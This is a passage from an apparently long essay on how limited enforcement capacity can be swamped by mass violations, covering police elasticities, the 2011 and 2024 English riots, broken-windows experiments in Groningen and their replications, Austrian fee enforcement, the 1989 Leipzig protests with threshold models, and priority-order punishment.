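More police start the same loop in the other direction. If 1% more police raise the capacity to punish by 1%, crime falls by a total of e/(1 − e) per cent. For violent crime, Chalfin and McCrary's figure of 0.34 implies an e of about 0.25, so a shock that would raise violent crime by 10% without the loop would raise it by about 13% with it. For murder, e is about 0.4 and the final rise is about 17%. These figures assume that police reduce crime only through the risk of punishment and that every additional crime strains capacity. If either assumption is too strong, the loop is weaker still.

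Elasticities of this size are good evidence that policing deters or prevents crime, and they suggest that the feedback amplifies shocks only modestly. They do not show whether a city has a tipping point, because a crime rate can persist only where e is less than one. Even in a city with two stable crime rates, a researcher who measured small changes around either one would find a moderate elasticity.

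Police strikes are useful because only a large shock can show what happens far from normal police levels. Extrapolated in a straight line, an elasticity of −0.67 implies that murder would rise by 67% if every officer disappeared. Mancha's estimate for the worst days of Brazilian strikes is almost the same, while Aziani's for Ceará is much higher. In Copenhagen, robberies other than political raids rose to more than twenty times the 1943 rate, whereas even an elasticity of −1 would imply only a doubling. Losing all police can therefore increase crime by more than the effect of losing a few would suggest. That is compatible with tipping, but it could also happen in a city with only one equilibrium at each level of policing, if deterrence weakened sharply as the risk of punishment approached zero.

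### The riots of 2011 and 2024

In a riot, the police remain but the violators outnumber them. Rioting began in Tottenham in north London on Saturday 6 August 2011, two days after police shot dead a local man, Mark Duggan. London had about 3,500 officers on duty for the disorder that night, 4,300 on Sunday and 6,000 on Monday, when trouble reached 22 of the 32 boroughs. Even if all 6,000 had gone to those boroughs, there would have been fewer than 300 per borough on average. Officers often had to hold a line or protect firefighters while people looted shops nearby.

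An official panel estimated that 13,000 to 15,000 people took part in the riots across England over five days, but nobody has a reliable count for each night. For *Reading the Riots* (2011), the Guardian and the London School of Economics interviewed 270 rioters. Many said they joined in because the police seemed to have lost control and the usual rules no longer applied. Their accounts fit swamping, although people may cite opportunity to excuse what they did.

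On Tuesday the police put 16,000 officers on London's streets, many from other forces, and the city was largely quiet, though serious rioting broke out in Manchester and Salford the same night. Like the additional ticket-writers in the car park, the reinforcements were needed only briefly. They may not have been the only reason for the calm in London, because shops had closed early and the courts had begun to hear the first cases.

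The police could catch some offenders later, which spread one night's violations over many days of enforcement capacity. Suppose all 1,000 of Kleiman's drivers park illegally one morning, when the ticket-writer can issue only 100 tickets a day. If a camera has recorded their number plates, the ticket-writer can send the remaining 900 tickets over the next nine days. Each driver then faces a certain $30 fine instead of a 10% chance of one, and a driver who expects this will pay to park.

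Police cannot clear a backlog of offences by punishing them later if new violations keep outnumbering punishments. If 1,000 drivers break the rules each day and police issue 100 tickets, the backlog grows by 900 a day and most drivers effectively escape. Delayed punishment also requires evidence that lasts, and people must expect the punishment when they decide whether to offend. In Copenhagen, Trolle's office promised to pass serious reports to the police when they returned, but in most cases nobody had collected fingerprints or questioned witnesses, and offenders could not know when the police would be back.

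London detectives gathered some 200,000 hours of camera footage as evidence, published pictures of suspects and continued making arrests for months. By August 2012, courts in England had dealt with about 3,100 people for the riots and sentenced more than 2,100. About 1,400 went directly to prison, for an average of 17 months, compared with less than 4 months for similar offences in 2010. If the panel's estimate of the number of rioters is right, more than one in five appeared in court and about one in ten went to prison. Punishment was far from certain, but it was much more likely than officers could have made it through arrests on the night.

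Bell, Jaitman and Machin (2014), in *Crime Deterrence*, found that in the six months after the riots, offences of the types rioters had committed fell across London, including in areas without any rioting. Other types of crime rose. Bell and colleagues attributed this to the long sentences, which may have led offenders to switch to crimes that the courts were not punishing more heavily.

The pattern is hard to explain by a general change in policing, which would probably have reduced other crimes too. But the courts became harsher while the police were making an unusual effort to identify offenders, so the study cannot separate the effect of more severe punishment from that of more likely punishment. Crime may also have fallen because some of the most active offenders were in prison. The study compares crime before and after, so it shows how people behaved once they had seen the punishments,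 which many rioters apparently did not expect on the first nights.

Riots broke out again in the summer of 2024. False rumours that a Muslim asylum seeker had murdered three girls in Southport on 29 July led to attacks on mosques, police and hotels housing asylum seekers in towns across England. The police again identified suspects from video, much of it posted online by the rioters. By the end of August they had made about 1,280 arrests and brought nearly 800 charges. The memory of 2011 had not prevented the riots, though nobody knows how many people it deterred from joining them.

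The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had been England's chief prosecutor in 2011, and he said in 2012 that the speed of the prosecutions had probably done more than the length of the sentences to restore order, because people gamble on whether they will be caught. In 2024 the courts again moved quickly, and judges handed down the first substantial prison sentences on 7 August. The police had prepared for more than 100 further gatherings that evening, but most did not take place. The sentences may have deterred people, but so may the roughly 6,000 specially trained officers the police had ready and the thousands of anti-racism demonstrators who filled the streets where the gatherings were planned.

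Fast prosecutions also moved the shortage to England's prisons, which were already almost full. Later that month, the government held some defendants in the north of England in police cells until a prison place became free. In September it began releasing other prisoners early under a plan it had announced before the riots.

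## Litter and graffiti in Groningen and whether visible violations spread

Many of the English rioters of 2011 said they joined in because the police seemed to have lost control and because the usual rules no longer applied. The first reason is about the risk of punishment, and the second is about what other people accept. Seeing others break a rule could change beliefs about either, but only a change in perceived risk is part of enforcement swamping.

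The political scientist James Q. Wilson and the criminologist George Kelling published their broken windows theory in The Atlantic in 1982. They argued that litter, graffiti and other minor disorder lead to serious crime if nobody deals with them. An unrepaired window signals that "no one cares", they wrote, and so "breaking more windows costs nothing". Kleiman took up the second idea, treating disorder as a sign that offenders face little risk of punishment.

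Lanfear (2017), in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, described two ways this happens, according to the theory. Disorder may embolden offenders directly, because they expect nobody to stop or report them. It may also frighten residents, who then avoid the streets, stop confronting troublemakers or move away. When residents withdraw, a neighbourhood loses its capacity to control violations just as they increase. But withdrawal can take years, so experiments have mostly tested the direct effect.

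### Six experiments in public places

For *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg ran six experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen. In each, they arranged a public place so that people could see or hear that someone had broken one rule, then counted how many of them broke a different rule. They compared this with how people behaved when the place was in order.

| Place | Violation that people saw or heard | Violation that researchers counted | Place in order | Place in disorder |
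|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alley with parked bicycles | Graffiti, next to a sign forbidding it | Littering | 33% | 69% |
| Entrance to a car park | Bicycles locked to a fence, against a police notice | Using a closed entrance | 27% | 82% |
| Supermarket parking garage | Shopping trolleys left lying around | Littering | 30% | 58% |
| Bicycle shed near a station | Illegal fireworks | Littering | 52% | 80% |
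| Postbox | Graffiti on the box | Stealing an envelope with €5 | 13% | 27% |
| Postbox | Litter on the ground | Stealing an envelope with €5 | 13% | 25% |

In the alley, the researchers attached a flyer to the handlebars of each bicycle. The owner had to remove it to ride away, and there were no bins nearby. They used the same flyer in the shed, and in the garage they put it under windscreen wipers.

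At the car park, the researchers blocked the main entrance with a fence but left a gap of about 50 centimetres. One notice told people to take a 200-metre detour, and another told them not to lock bicycles to the fence. Four bicycles stood there throughout, either locked to the fence or a metre away from it. For the fireworks, they set off firecrackers out of sight two weeks before New Year, an offence that carried a €60 fine. The envelope stuck out of the postbox, with a banknote showing through its window.

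Keizer and colleagues tested whether seeing one rule broken weakens respect for rules in general. They used different rules because people who litter where others have littered may be copying what they see, or may think that one more piece makes no difference. Neither explains why someone who sees graffiti would steal an envelope. They argued that people want to behave appropriately but also want to enjoy themselves and to gain, and that seeing others behave inappropriately weakens the first motive, so laziness or greed has more influence.

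Widespread graffiti can swamp enforcement against theft and lower a thief's risk of punishment if the same officers have to deal with both offences. If the police ignore graffiti, it takes up none of their capacity, and any effect on theft must work through people's beliefs or motives.

### How well the results hold up

The evidence on theft was thin. The percentages correspond to thefts by 9 of 71 people at the clean postbox, 16 of 60 at the one with graffiti and 18 of 72 at the one with litter. Keizer and colleagues reported a probability of 0.047 that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the littered and clean postboxes, but their test statistic corresponds to a probability of about 0.06, above the usual 0.05 limit.

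Wicherts and Bakker (2014), in *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics*, objected that the observers had no written rules for scoring behaviour, did not check their scores against a second observer's, and might have been biased. The statistical tests also assumed that each person decided independently, although people who pass at about the same time may influence one another. Wicherts and Bakker warned that checking results while still collecting data, or running many tests, makes false positives more likely.

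In *Doing field studies* (2014), Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg replied that research in real public places limits how much researchers can randomise and control. They argued that an effect should be judged by the accumulated results of replications, including those that use other settings and methods.

Some replications found similar effects. *Are Academics Messy?* (2009) reports that 18% of users littered in a university common room when it was clean and 59% when it was messy. In *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation* (2015), Keuschnigg and Wolbring repeated the flyer experiment at two student dormitories in Munich. Littering rose from 35% to 54% after they scattered rubbish around the bicycles. But they always ran the clean version first, so some students may have dropped the second flyer because they were annoyed to find another one.

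Keuschnigg and Wolbring left letters containing money on the ground near two postboxes. Of 540 people who noticed a letter, 13% stole it when the surroundings were clean and 20% when two wrecked bicycles stood nearby. The share who posted it fell from 19% to 12%.

A larger experiment in Seattle found that disorder had no effect on theft. In *Disorder and Social Control*, Lanfear, Matsueda and Beach observed 3,481 people passing a letter with a visible $5 note. There were 28 thefts without added litter and graffiti and 28 with them, 1.6% of passers-by each time. If disorder had doubled theft, as in Groningen, there would have been almost 60 thefts with the added litter and graffiti. Disorder did reduce the share of people who posted the letter, from 10.4% to 7.6%.

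The fall in posting can make theft appear to rise when theft is measured as a share of the letters picked up. In an earlier part of the Seattle data, Lanfear found that thieves took 14% of the letters picked up in clean surroundings and 22% in disorderly ones, but the theft rate among all passers-by, the great majority of whom ignored the letter, was almost the same. This way of measuring theft cannot explain the Groningen result, because Keizer and colleagues counted people who left the envelope alone. Disorder could still increase crime through the fall in posting, because a thief is more likely to find a letter that stays on the ground longer.

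The envelope's position may also explain the difference between the cities, since it hung from the postbox in Groningen and lay on the pavement in Seattle. But it lay on the ground in Munich too, and Lanfear found that people in Seattle were no more likely to take or post it when it was placed on the box. *Revisiting Broken Windows* (Volker, 2017) reports 84 experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods. The effects were smaller than in the original studies and varied with the neighbourhood and the person. Disorder probably encourages some minor violations, especially littering, but the doubling of theft in Groningen does not reliably predict how disorder affects theft elsewhere.

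### Whether others care or nobody punishes

Keizer and colleagues did not think that passers-by were responding to a lower risk of punishment. The police in Groningen generally tolerated littering, so someone in the alley had little reason to fear a fine, with or without graffiti. The police did not tolerate theft, and people would be unlikely to conclude from litter on the street that the police did.

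This argument is weaker for the car park. The same local police had apparently posted both notices, side by side, and the locked bicycles showed that nobody was enforcing one of them, so a driver could reasonably infer that nobody was enforcing the other. The car park experiment also produced the largest effect of the six, an increase of 55 percentage points.

Bystanders and neighbours can also punish violations by objecting to them. Keuschnigg and Wolbring argued that people use disorder to judge how likely such objections are, even where the police do nothing. Someone holding an unwanted flyer may worry more about a rebuke than a fine, and an alley full of graffiti suggests that nobody there will complain.

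The Seattle researchers tested whether such an inference would be correct. An actor dropped litter in front of passers-by, close to a bin and a sign forbidding littering. In 576 trials, 13 people objected in clean surroundings and 13 in surroundings with litter and graffiti, a rate of 4.5% in each case. The experiment gives no sign that disorder lowers the actual risk of a rebuke, though with so few objections it could have missed a moderate difference.

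Keuschnigg and Wolbring also varied the amount of money in their letters. With €5 showing, theft rose from 10% in clean surroundings to 21% in disorderly ones. With €10 the effect was weaker, and with €100 it disappeared. They suggested that people rely on superficial cues when little is at stake but think harder about the consequences when the gains and penalties are larger.

That is plausible, but a norm signal could produce the same pattern if people object more strongly to stealing €100 than €5. Neither the Groningen nor the Munich experiments measured what passers-by believed about punishment, so their results do not show which explanation is right. The €100 result suggests that both kinds of signal have less influence on more serious offences, although it rests on only 180 people.

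### Broadcasting fees in Austria

A better test would change what people hear about punishment without changing how much rule-breaking they see. Austria's broadcasting fee comes close to providing such a test. Households with a television or radio had to register and pay more than €200 a year, but they could receive the broadcasts without paying. Inspectors looked for unregistered households, which faced substantial fines if caught. Neither evasion nor inspections are visible from the street, as litter is.

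In *Enforcement Spillovers*, Rincke and Traxler (2011) used snowfall as a quasi-experiment, because snow makes it harder for inspectors to travel but presumably has little other effect on whether a household pays. They found that for every three households the inspectors caught, one other household began to comply without any contact with an inspector. An earlier version, *Deterrence through Word of Mouth*, attributes this to neighbours telling each other about the inspections.

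This is hard to explain as a norm signal. A neighbour who complains about being caught reveals that they had been evading the fee, which should make evasion seem more normal and reduce payment. Payment rose instead, so the news that inspectors were catching people probably mattered more.

Conversely, among households that inspectors would not have visited anyway, fewer began to pay where snow kept inspectors away. Swamping depends on this response to a lower risk of punishment, although here snow, rather than a growing number of violators, lowered the risk.

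A separate experiment in 2005 sent suspected evaders different letters. One warned of legal and financial consequences, another made a moral appeal, and a third said that most people paid. Traxler reported in *Can Moral Suasion Effectively Induce Compliance with the Law?* that only the warning significantly increased compliance compared with a plain letter. The published study, by Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler, found that telling people most others paid also increased compliance in municipalities where residents believed evasion was common. Information about others' behaviour can therefore help when it corrects a mistaken belief, but the warning had a more general effect.

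Drago, Mengel and Traxler then examined how the effect of these letters spread through a network of more than 500,000 households in rural Austria. According to the Hertie School's *Contagious compliance*, the letters also led neighbours who had not received one to comply, especially those living close to a recipient. An authority with little capacity might therefore do better to spread its letters across many neighbourhoods than to send them all to one, since neighbours who each receive a letter have less to tell one another.

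People have a reason to think about getting caught when they evade an annual bill of more than €200 that they don't have when they drop a flyer left on their bicycle. Norm signals may therefore explain much of the littering in Groningen, while risk signals matter more for fees, taxes and crimes with serious penalties. Swamping is a concern mainly where risk signals matter more, so the Austrian studies are better evidence for it than the Groningen experiments.

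### From minor disorder to serious crime

Wilson and Kelling were concerned with robbery and violence, which researchers cannot provoke in an experiment. Sampson and Raudenbush (1999) instead filmed streets in Chicago and compared the visible disorder with crime rates. They also surveyed residents about collective efficacy, neighbours' shared willingness to step in when something is wrong. Once they accounted for this, disorder no longer predicted crime, except for robbery. They concluded that weak collective efficacy causes both disorder and crime.

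Xu, Fiedler and Flaming objected that disorder may weaken collective efficacy, as Wilson and Kelling had proposed. In that case, comparing only neighbourhoods with equal collective efficacy would hide part of disorder's effect.

O'Brien, Farrell and Welsh later reviewed the wider research and found that disorder does not cause people to break the law (Northeastern University, 2019). Studies that had found harmful effects often left out other features of the neighbourhood, such as poverty, or used the same residents' opinions to measure both disorder and its consequences.

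Harcourt and Ludwig (2006) studied Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered housing vouchers by lottery to families in public housing in five American cities. The vouchers allowed some families to move to less poor and less disorderly neighbourhoods. If disorder strongly encouraged crime, the families who moved should have committed less of it, but Harcourt and Ludwig found no such reduction. Moving also changed people's schools, neighbours and opportunities to offend, which could have offset a benefit from living with less disorder. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a large effect of disorder on crime.

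Harcourt and Ludwig also re-examined New York, where police made many more arrests for minor offences in the 1990s as crime fell. Kelling and Sousa had found that violent crime fell most in the precincts with the most such arrests. Harcourt and Ludwig pointed out that these precincts had also seen the largest increases in crime during the crack cocaine epidemic, so their crime rates would probably have fallen furthest anyway as it passed.

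Policing disorder can still reduce crime, depending on how the police do it. Braga, Welsh and Schnell pooled 30 tests in a 2015 meta-analysis and found a modest reduction overall. The reduction was largest where police worked with residents and others to solve problems at particular places. Aggressive campaigns of arrests for minor offences had no significant effect. They found the same difference when they updated the analysis in 2024.

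Limited enforcement capacity is one possible reason. Each arrest for a minor offence takes time that officers and courts could spend on serious crime. Clearing a derelict lot or improving street lighting costs money, but it can keep preventing offences without anyone having to catch and punish each offender.

A randomised experiment in Lowell, Massachusetts, supports this account. Braga and Bond (2008) had the police deal with disorder in half of 34 crime hot spots, where calls to the police then fell by about 20% relative to the others. Changes to the places, such as securing vacant lots, seemed to account for more of the fall than arrests for minor offences. However, Braga and Bond did not randomise the tactics used at each hot spot, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the tactics worked as a package than that any one of them worked best.

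## Leipzig in 1989 and the sudden collapse of obedience to a regime

In Leipzig in the autumn of 1989, people could see the rule-breakers in the street, whereas people in Groningen could only guess from litter or graffiti how many others had broken a rule. East Germany's ruling communist party, the SED, did not permit opposition protests. Susanne Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) described mass demonstrations as unheard of after June 1953, when Soviet tanks put down a revolt of about 500,000 people. But in two months, the crowds that gathered in Leipzig on Mondays grew from about 1,200 people to several hundred thousand. The Berlin Wall opened three days after the largest march, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

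### The Monday demonstrations

The protests grew out of prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church, where a small congregation had met on Mondays since the early 1980s. Around 1,200 people gathered there on 4 September 1989, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* The security forces avoided violence that evening because the city was hosting its trade fair. A week later they arrested 120 people in the churchyard, and many activists went to prison for several months.

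On 25 September, police blocked the roads to the market square, so the crowd turned the other way and marched along the ring road around the old town. This apparently surprised the police, who did nothing, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *September 25, 1989*. On 2 October, a police line gave way under pressure from a much larger crowd. Officers with helmets, shields, batons and dogs then used more force than Leipzig had yet seen that autumn, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig.

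| Monday | Estimated crowd | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | Secret police tore down banners |
| 11 September | not given | Police arrested 120 people |
| 18 September | 3,000 | Police cordoned off the church |
| 25 September | 5,000–8,000 | First march on the ring road |
| 2 October | 20,000–25,000 | Marchers broke a police line, and police then beat them back |
| 9 October | 70,000 | About 8,000 security forces assembled, then withdrew |
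| 16 October | up to 120,000 | The SED leader, Erich Honecker, resigned two days later |
| 23 October | 200,000–250,000 | Hardly any police appeared |
| 6 November | 300,000–500,000 | The Berlin Wall opened three days later |

Schindelbeck points out in *Jeder bringt noch einen mit* that the crowd roughly tripled every week between 18 September and 9 October. The later figures are less certain, with estimates for 6 November ranging from Lohmann's "more than 300,000" to the 500,000 given in Runde Ecke Leipzig's *November 6, 1989*.

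### Who held back on 9 October

On 8 October, after protests in many cities on East Germany's fortieth anniversary, Honecker ordered regional party leaders to prevent further "riots". *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, by the historian Hertle, reconstructs what followed in Leipzig. The authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers, secret police and factory militiamen, and told a further 5,000 party members and officials to argue with the demonstrators. The police planned to prevent a march from forming. If one formed anyway, they would split it up, surround the parts and arrest the ringleaders.

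The authorities also tried to frighten people into staying at home. They warned factory workers to avoid the centre after 4 p.m. and told mothers to collect their children from city-centre nurseries by 3 p.m. Hospitals set up emergency beds and stocked thousands of extra units of blood, according to *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* (Schneider, 1990). Armoured trucks stood ready in a police courtyard, and each driver had a submachine gun and 60 rounds.

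Six well-known citizens, among them the conductor Kurt Masur and three local party secretaries, issued an appeal for calm and promised dialogue. Clergy read it out in four churches, and broadcasters repeated it that evening. When the prayers ended, tens of thousands of people converged on the centre within 15 minutes. By 6.30 p.m. more than 70,000 were moving along the ring road, though the police had expected 50,000 at most.

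The Leipzig police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, called the interior minister at 6.35 p.m. and got permission for his forces only to protect themselves. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the regional party, then ordered them to act only if demonstrators attacked. According to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*, he did so on his own authority because he could not reach Honecker by telephone. He had also asked Egon Krenz, the party leadership's security chief, whether to break up the march at the railway station, but the marchers had passed it by the time Krenz called back.

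Krenz's supporters later credited him with the peaceful outcome, but on Hertle's timeline Krenz's answer came too late to affect it. It is also unclear whether anyone had to overrule a specific order to shoot, a question Schneider considered still open in 1990. Straßenburg and Hackenberg did abandon a plan to attack the march, and Hertle attributes their decision to the unexpected size of the crowd.

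### Why two similar crowds can end differently

Many people in Leipzig would presumably march only if enough others did. In the car park, a driver's threshold depended on the cost of parking legally. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) used thresholds more broadly, to sum up whatever benefits and drawbacks a person sees in joining. His main example was a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows.

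In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person would riot once a certain number of others were rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. The person with threshold 2 now sees two and joins as well, and the riot spreads in this way to all 100 people in the square.

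If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but no one joins in because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people rioting at time t, and let H(r) be the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. Then

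r(t + 1) = H(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when H(r) equals r. In the altered crowd this happens at 1%, because nobody has a threshold of exactly 1.

Granovetter found a similar result with a less artificial set of thresholds, a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is just below about 12.2, roughly six of the 100 people riot, but when it is just above, almost all of them do. The two crowds have the same average threshold, and a survey would struggle to detect the difference in spread.

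Chance also affects the outcome. Suppose that thresholds across a large city run evenly from 0 to 99 and that 100 residents gather at random. The group has a 37% chance of containing no instigator, in which case nothing happens. It has a further 14% chance of containing one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1, in which case the instigator riots alone. The same city could therefore have a mass riot one week and a lone rioter the next, although nobody's views have changed.

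This extreme sensitivity comes partly from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people sometimes act too early or too late. In one version of the model, someone who needs to see two rioters but sees only one has a 45% chance of joining anyway. A single gap in the thresholds then rarely stops a riot, and outcomes become more predictable. But random behaviour can also lead someone to start a riot when no one's threshold is low enough, so an apparently passive population may still revolt.

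### Hidden opinions and turnout as information

An observer who wanted to predict a revolt would need to know people's thresholds, and people living under a dictatorship have good reason to conceal them. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this preference falsification: publicly supporting a position one privately rejects. In this model, people weigh the rewards of siding with the government or the opposition against the discomfort of lying about their views. A person sides with the opposition when

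A(S) + I(x) > G(1 − S) + I(1 − x).

Here x, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the person privately favours the opposition, and S is the share of public support they expect the opposition to have. A and G are the social rewards of siding with the opposition and the government, and I is the comfort of being honest. Each increases with the quantity in its brackets. As S rises, people with weaker private objections to the government switch sides, which raises S again. Until that process starts, these people applaud the government, which makes it look stronger than it is.

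Kuran's main example was Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah fled, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. As late as December 1978, aides to the exiled opposition leader Ayatollah Khomeini were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. Kuran later applied the argument to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991) and predicted that revolutions would keep surprising the world.

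Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, treated turnout at the Leipzig protests as evidence about the regime itself. In this account, people knew only partly how bad the regime was. Because protesting was risky, others could infer from a large turnout that many people had found the regime intolerable.

*Rationality, Revolution, Revolt*, an earlier paper by Lohmann, argues that a protest's political effect depends on how far turnout exceeds expectations. A crowd of 70,000 has little effect if everyone expected 70,000. Moderates' participation is also more informative than that of committed opponents, who would march against almost any government. In *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age*, Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) argued from a model and the French Yellow Vests protests that violence by radicals drives moderates away. The Leipzig marchers' insistence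 on non-violence may have been so useful partly because it kept moderates marching.

The two accounts of Leipzig differ on what the marches revealed. Kuran argues that they showed people that others also opposed the government, which made it safer and more respectable to say so, while Lohmann argues that they also gave people reasons to turn against it. Lohmann's account can better explain why the demonstrations, which continued in five cycles until 1991, eventually shrank, since they would have had less left to reveal. But by then the protesters had also achieved much of what they wanted, which would have reduced turnout under either theory.

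Either account is hard to test with what people said afterwards. In late 1990, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents, many of whom said they had believed that their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann objected that by the time of the survey, respondents knew the revolution had succeeded. The same problem affects people's memories of what they had privately thought of the regime.

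### Why a large crowd may keep people at home

Citizens in Kuran's model ignore their own effect on the outcome because one person's effect is negligible, whereas those in Lohmann's model take it into account, so the two models make different predictions about large crowds.

In Lohmann's example, ten people each gain 1 if at least three of them revolt. Each person's private cost of taking part is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A person's participation is decisive only if exactly two of the other nine take part. If each person joins when their cost is below C, the chance of this is 36C²(1 − C)⁷. In equilibrium this chance must equal C, so C is 0, about 0.036 or about 0.28. The same ten people may therefore never revolt, succeed about once in 200 attempts, or succeed more than half the time, depending on what they expect of one another.

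But if each of the others had an 80% chance of joining, one person's chance of being decisive would be only about 0.03%. Almost everyone would then prefer to stay at home and let the others act, which economists call free-riding.

In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and Zhang asked more than 1,000 university students in Hong Kong how many others they expected at a pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. They then told a random subset how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Students who learned that more were going than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that fewer were going became more likely to.

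The march was an annual, authorised event whose participants ran little risk of punishment, so a larger crowd could not make them much safer. The experiment therefore does not show whether safety in numbers would outweigh free-riding at an event like that of 9 October. The effect of numbers also varies between groups. In an experiment reported in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel, Hermle and Roth told supporters of two German movements to expect either a low or a high turnout. Right-wing supporters became less willing to protest when they expected a larger crowd on their own side. Left-wing supporters became more willing, by 5.8% according to the University of Cologne, apparently because they enjoyed the company.

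### What the crowd changed in Leipzig

Enforcement swamping is the fall in each person's risk of punishment as a crowd grows. A growing crowd can also change what people learn about one another and whether the police and army obey, but these effects are not swamping.

That risk certainly fell in one respect. If the crowd on 11 September was about as large as the previous week's, the 120 people arrested were a tenth of it. The same number of arrests on 9 October would have been about one person in 580. But people also feared being shot that evening. Lohmann judged from diaries and other accounts that the expected harm from taking part was greater on 9 October than at any other demonstration. Turnout still nearly tripled, so a lower risk is a poor explanation for it.

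It explains the following weeks better. According to *9 October in Leipzig*, West German television, which many East Germans could watch, soon spread the news that the security forces had withdrawn. People elsewhere learned both that many others opposed the government and that it had not attacked the protesters, so it is hard to tell which of these led them to join. Being in the crowd could also reduce fear directly. Schindelbeck quoted a 37-year-old woman who remembered seeing police near the station but feeling strong and unafraid.

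The enforcers were wavering before the march began. One factory militia battalion arrived at full strength, but Hertle found that five companies had only 40% to 58% of their members. The rest had stayed at home or changed sides. They could not have been reacting to the 70,000 marchers, who had not yet assembled, though earlier marches may have influenced them. Lack of capacity was part of the problem for the police. Their commanders saw no way to push such a large crowd off the ring road, and a morale report the next day recorded officers saying that police methods could no longer deal with the protests. But the police still had guns, so a massacre remained possible despite the size of the crowd.

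Enforcers have thresholds too. An officer who refuses an order alone can expect severe punishment, but a state cannot easily court-martial half its army, so each refusal makes the next one safer. Enforcement can therefore be swamped by refusals among the enforcers themselves. These refusals also reduce the state's capacity to punish protesters, so fewer protesters are needed to reach the tipping point.

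### When soldiers obey

A few months earlier, soldiers in Beijing had obeyed orders to suppress mass protests. In mid-May 1989, about a million people filled the centre of the city, more than ever marched in Leipzig. The government declared martial law on 20 May, but crowds blocked the first troops and the army withdrew them. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the best-equipped armies near the capital, refused to lead it against the protesters. The leadership replaced him and his army went in without him. A military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. On the night of 3–4 June, soldiers shot their way to Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds of people and perhaps several thousand.

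Xu's refusal did not spread far enough to stop the operation. China's leaders had two weeks to replace him and bring in units from other regions, whereas the commanders in Leipzig had minutes to decide what to do about a crowd already on the move. The 1953 revolt in East Germany also shows that numbers alone do not bring down a government. About seven times as many people took part in it as marched on 9 October, but the Soviet army was willing to fight them. By 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was unwilling to use force to save the SED.

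In Bangladesh, security forces fired on student-led protests in July and August 2024 but failed to stop them. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died. Reuters reported that on the evening of 4 August, the army chief and his generals decided that soldiers would not shoot civilians to enforce a curfew. The next day, huge crowds marched into the capital, Dhaka, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India. Nepal's government fell faster in September 2025. Police killed 19 protesters on the first day of mass demonstrations, crowds burned the parliament building on the second, and the prime minister resigned that afternoon.

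Iran's government survived the protests that began among Tehran shopkeepers in late December 2025 over the collapse of the currency and spread across the country. On 8 and 9 January 2026, security forces fired on the crowds while the government shut down the internet. The government acknowledged about 3,100 deaths, and human rights groups reported far more. Protesters left the streets without any large-scale defection by the security forces. In February 1979, by contrast, the army declared itself neutral, and what remained of the shah's government collapsed the same day.

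In each of these cases, the government's survival was more closely tied to how its armed forces behaved than to the size of the crowd or the number of dead. But generals have reason to abandon a government they think is doomed, so their refusal to shoot may be partly a response to the protests' success. A handful of well-known cases cannot show how often a crowd changes soldiers' minds rather than revealing that they had already changed.

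## Announcing who will be punished first, from the laboratory to property tax in Lima

Someone in a crowd of 70,000 can hope that the police will arrest somebody else. An authority can remove that hope for a few people at a time by announcing whom it will punish first. Kleiman argued that concentrating enforcement this way can undo mass violation without extra capacity. Authorities often can't use the more obvious remedy, a penalty so heavy that even a small risk of it deters everyone. *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (2021) cites the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against excessive punishment, as an example of this constraint.

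### Why nobody wants to be first

In Kleiman's example of Al and Bob, from a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, complying costs $10 and the penalty is $15. Both violate if the authority can punish only one of them and picks at random. Kleiman also considered an authority that instead announces it will punish Al whenever both violate. This is a priority order, a public ranking of whom the authority will punish first if several people violate at once.

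| Al | Bob | Costs if the authority picks at random | Costs if Al is first in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Complies | Al $10, Bob $10 | Al $10, Bob $10 |
| Complies | Violates | Al $10, Bob $15 | Al $10, Bob $15 |
| Violates | Complies | Al $15, Bob $10 | Al $15, Bob $10 |
| Violates | Violates | $7.50 each on average | Al $15, Bob $0 |

The announcement changes the costs only when both violate. Al now pays $15 if he violates, no matter what Bob does, so he complies. Bob can work out that he would then be the only violator and that the authority would be free to use its one punishment on him, so he complies too. The authority punishes nobody, and naming Bob instead would have worked equally well.

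If Charlie is third in line, he can expect both Al and Bob to comply, so he also faces certain punishment if he violates. The same reasoning applies to Dan, Edgar and anyone further down the list. In theory, one available punishment can keep any number of people obedient.

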